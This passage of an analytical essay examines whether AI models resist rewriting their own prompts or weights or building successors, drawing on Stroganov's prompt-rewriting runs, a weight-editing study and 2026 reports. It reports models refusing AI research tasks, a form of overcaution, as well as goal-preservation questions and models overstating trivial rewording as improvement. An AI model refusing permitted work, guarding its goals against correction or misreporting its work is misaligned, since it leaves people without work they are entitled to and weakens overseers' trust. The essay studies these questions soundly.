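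| Model | Freedom runs it stopped | Happiness runs it stopped | Improvement runs it stopped | Average final version | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17.7 | 44% |
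| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.0 | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. To see whether GPT-4o would stop on its own past the limit of 20, Stroganov let one of its improvement runs continue to version 101, and the model still did not stop.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and much less on the instruction. This is clearly true of the Claude models. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs.

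### Why some models stopped and others continued

The Claude models stopped because they found nothing to fix. After testing 19 scenarios, Opus wrote that it "could not identify clear failure modes" in its prompt. In several runs it wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" It also called further changes "dishonest" without evidence of a problem. Opus held about 14 test conversations per version and Sonnet about 18, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o.

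The models that continued often described rewording as progress. In version 50 of its long run, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called this "a genuine step forward". In one happiness run, Gemini invented a series of characters, each finding fault with the one before. The Gardener, for example, rejected the Weaver because a tapestry is dead and does not grow.

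Stroganov reports no model that stopped for fear of losing its identity or values. Each of the 54 runs produced at least one new prompt, including the 18 freedom runs, in which the models knew they didn't have to use the tools. So no model declined to change itself, although two soon stopped.

Stopping because nothing needs fixing belongs under doubtful benefit in the first section's table. It resembles a student declining a memory pill because her memory is already good enough. She may change her mind if she starts forgetting things, whereas someone who fears what the pill would do to her would still have a reason to refuse. A model that feared change would be expected to hesitate before its first revision, object more strongly to larger ones, and hold back even when it knew about a fault. The Claude models made their first revision readily and stopped after testing, which fits satisfaction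 better than fear.

Stroganov did not run the most direct test, which would be to show a model a fault after it had stopped and see whether it resumed. The Claude models also required evidence for changing a prompt but not for keeping it. That is sensible if changes are risky, but it may also reflect some status quo bias.

A satisfied AI could in principle hold up an intelligence explosion as effectively as a frightened one, because satisfaction and fear would both be motivational defeaters in Chalmers's sense. But satisfaction is easier to overcome, since a developer who wants a better system only has to point out something the current one does badly.

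In Stroganov's experiment, the happiness runs come closest to testing whether models protect their identity. GPT-4o's early prompts in one run included "As an AI, I don't experience emotions in the human sense". By version 10 it had removed every reference to being an AI, and its final prompt described finding deep joy "in the boundless dance of existence". In one of its runs, Grok-4 dropped its name in the first revision and called itself Lumen. The instructions invited models to explore different self-conceptions, but did not ask them to give up their names. These models changed their narrative identity without apparent reluctance, at least in the prompts they wrote.

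### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov checked a sample of the changes from the improvement runs. For each change, he took a question the model had used in its own tests and generated one answer under the old prompt and another under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Stroganov counted a preference only if both judgments agreed. He left out Gemini because its developer no longer offered that version.

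| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first revision, when the old prompt was empty. They made only three later changes in these runs, and Stroganov tested those with six questions. The new prompt did better on two, the old one did better on two, and the other two showed no reliable difference. This is too little evidence to show that the Claude models stopped at the right time, but it does not suggest that they gave up much by stopping.

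A model can readily modify itself without improving. GPT-4o's sampled changes ran from its first version to its 96th, and none made a difference that the model could reliably detect. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer GPT-5.1's earlier answers, which were shorter and more concrete.

None of the models recognised that a single test conversation might be misleading. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement was due to chance.

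### How constant the stated values were

For each model, most runs included clarity, curiosity and honesty as values, usually from the first version. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the freedom runs for terms related to domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. Even GPT-4o's run of 101 versions kept using the common words for values.

The wording was less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all its terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. The Claude models tended to lose such terms as they shortened their prompts. In one happiness run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It had described instructions about how to apply its values as "overhead". Gemini and GPT-4o kept adding and removing terms without shortening their prompts.

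A model may hold a value that its prompt doesn't mention. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without a system prompt, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' answers did. The differences were small, but they suggest that the values came from training rather than from the rewriting. If so, a model that cared about its goals had little reason to avoid a new prompt, much as a person can rewrite her CV without changing her character.

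The experiment is therefore a weak test of goal preservation. It is also small, with three runs per instruction, so one different outcome changes a model's stopping rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from mid-2024 and the newest models from late 2025. The models' developers may also have added hidden instructions. Stroganov did not measure the models' abilities on any outside test, so the results cannot show whether a model would accept a threat to its values in return for a large gain in ability.

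### A model that edits its own weights

Changing a model's weights can alter its values as well as its behaviour, so it is a better test. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights a copy of itself to edit. The model received graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and replace almost any of the copy's weights. It could run the copy 20 times to test a change. It could not use the automatic methods developers normally use to train models, so it had to work out each edit and write the code for it.

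The model doing the editing kept its original weights throughout. This is the arrangement suggested earlier for an AI worried about its successor, in which the old version tests the new one and can reject it.

In one session, the model's answers were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and it ran out of space on 80.5% of the practice problems. When it finished, it was right 96% of the time, so it inferred that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble reaching a conclusion. It then examined its hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. It first edited late layers, which mostly made things worse, so it tried layer 8.

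There it compared the average hidden state of 20 finished answers with that of 20 unfinished ones. Let *u* be a vector of length one pointing from the first average to the second, and *W* a matrix through which the layer writes its output. The model made this change to two such matrices:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW gives the part of the layer's output that lies along *u*, the direction associated with unfinished answers, so the edit weakened that part by 5%. Fan and colleagues tested the edited model on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

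They then ran eight more sessions with an additional safeguard. When the model selected an edit to keep, their software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model could not see. The model read the result and chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

| Session | Change in accuracy on the hidden practice problems | Model's decision | Accuracy on the 490 new problems (57.2% before editing) |
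|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 points | submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | +6.6 points | submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | no edit left to test | withdrew | not tested |
| 5 and 6 | +0.2 points each | withdrew | not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 points | submitted | 63.8% |

The best edit, from session 8, improved accuracy by 6.6 points. It raised a single setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of one type. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

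Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose each time a submitted edit replaced the previous one. But every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. The steady rise also depended on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, session 2's weaker edit would have replaced session 8's better one. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself once, which is well short of Chalmers's chain of AIs.

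### Why the model withdrew its edits

The reported withdrawals were all based on test results, not on concerns about the model's values. In sessions 3, 4 and 7, the model rejected every edit it tried because of its own test results. In sessions 5 and 6, the measured gain of 0.2 points was much smaller than the margin of error. In an earlier session, the model withdrew an edit because it helped with ten problems the model had picked but not with a broader set.

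These withdrawals also followed instructions. The model's task was to find an edit that reduced unfinished answers without significantly lowering accuracy, and to make no edit if it could not find one. The opening message described the weights as the model's own, but Fan and colleagues report no objection from the model to changing them.

The model was asked only to get better at mathematics, so it had little reason to think about its values. Fan and colleagues tested the edits only on mathematics problems. An edit might have made the model less honest or more willing to help with a crime, and these tests would not have detected it. An AI committed to goal preservation would want to check for such effects before submitting an edit.

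Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 had the same tools but did much worse. The version with 2 billion parameters never edited its weights, but this is not good evidence of reluctance, because 90% of its code failed to run and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The version with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Without the original weights as a backup, the edit would have ruined the model, so a model of that size would have had good reason to avoid editing itself.

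### AI research under human direction

AI companies already use models to help build better ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, the figure cited in the first section. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so the figure's accuracy depends partly on how reliable those ratings are.

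Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company thought this had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

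If models were reluctant to create successors, they might refuse some AI research tasks. Three papers from 2026 document models refusing such tasks, but none reports a model refusing because it feared for its own identity or final goals.

The closest case is in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused research tasks. Their reasons were concern about involvement in "self training", discomfort with the particular research, and worry about changes that would directly affect models in public use. The concern about self training could equally reflect fear of being changed or a belief that an AI should not influence its own training. The two models refused tasks with a safety-related purpose much more often than general ones. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus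 4.1 refused far less.

Sonnet 4.5 once objected to misleading other models about their situation, but agreed after a researcher gave it a file explaining why the work was important. Because a good explanation overcame the objection, it seems more like doubt about the task than dread of its result.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a firmer refusal. Claude declined every request to train a model to report contentment. It refused because of its values, broadly understood, but the refusal seems to concern how people should treat AI systems, or whether a model's reports should be honest, rather than whether Claude's own goals would survive. Claude was more willing to cooperate when a request was more valuable for safety research.

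The third case comes from *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for someone else's code and refused to edit them because they might be malicious. The refusals had nothing to do with identity or values. The researchers responded by telling every model in its instructions that the files were its own.

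Three papers are an incomplete record. Developers' own reports may describe other refusals, and minor reluctance may go unrecorded if a researcher rewords the request and tries again.

### Why compliance shows so little

Developers train models to do the work people assign them, so a model's cooperation is weak evidence of what it would choose for itself. An engineer may design a machine that will replace her because she needs the salary, though she might not have built it in her spare time. A model that helps design its successor has even less opportunity to show a preference, since it does not choose its employer or its project.

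The work also comes in small pieces. A model might correct an error in a data file or make a program run faster, and neither task looks much like building a successor. A model that would object to the whole project might not object to any of its parts. The work also usually leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so it does not test whether the model would accept a change to itself.

However, an intelligence explosion might occur even if no model wants a more intelligent successor, as long as developers keep assigning the work of building one and models keep doing it. Chalmers's argument requires AI systems to use their ability to create better ones, whatever their reason. A model's own preferences would matter more if it could refuse effectively or choose its own projects.

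Stroganov's freedom runs come closer to an unprompted choice, but they still gave the model rewriting tools and suggested ways to use them. Researchers could learn more by giving a model a long assignment unrelated to AI and listing permission to edit its own instructions or weights among many other permissions. If the model never used that permission, they could offer it an edit that would clearly help with the assignment, then a similar edit that would also change one of its values. A model that accepted only the first edit would be protecting its goals rather than avoiding all change.
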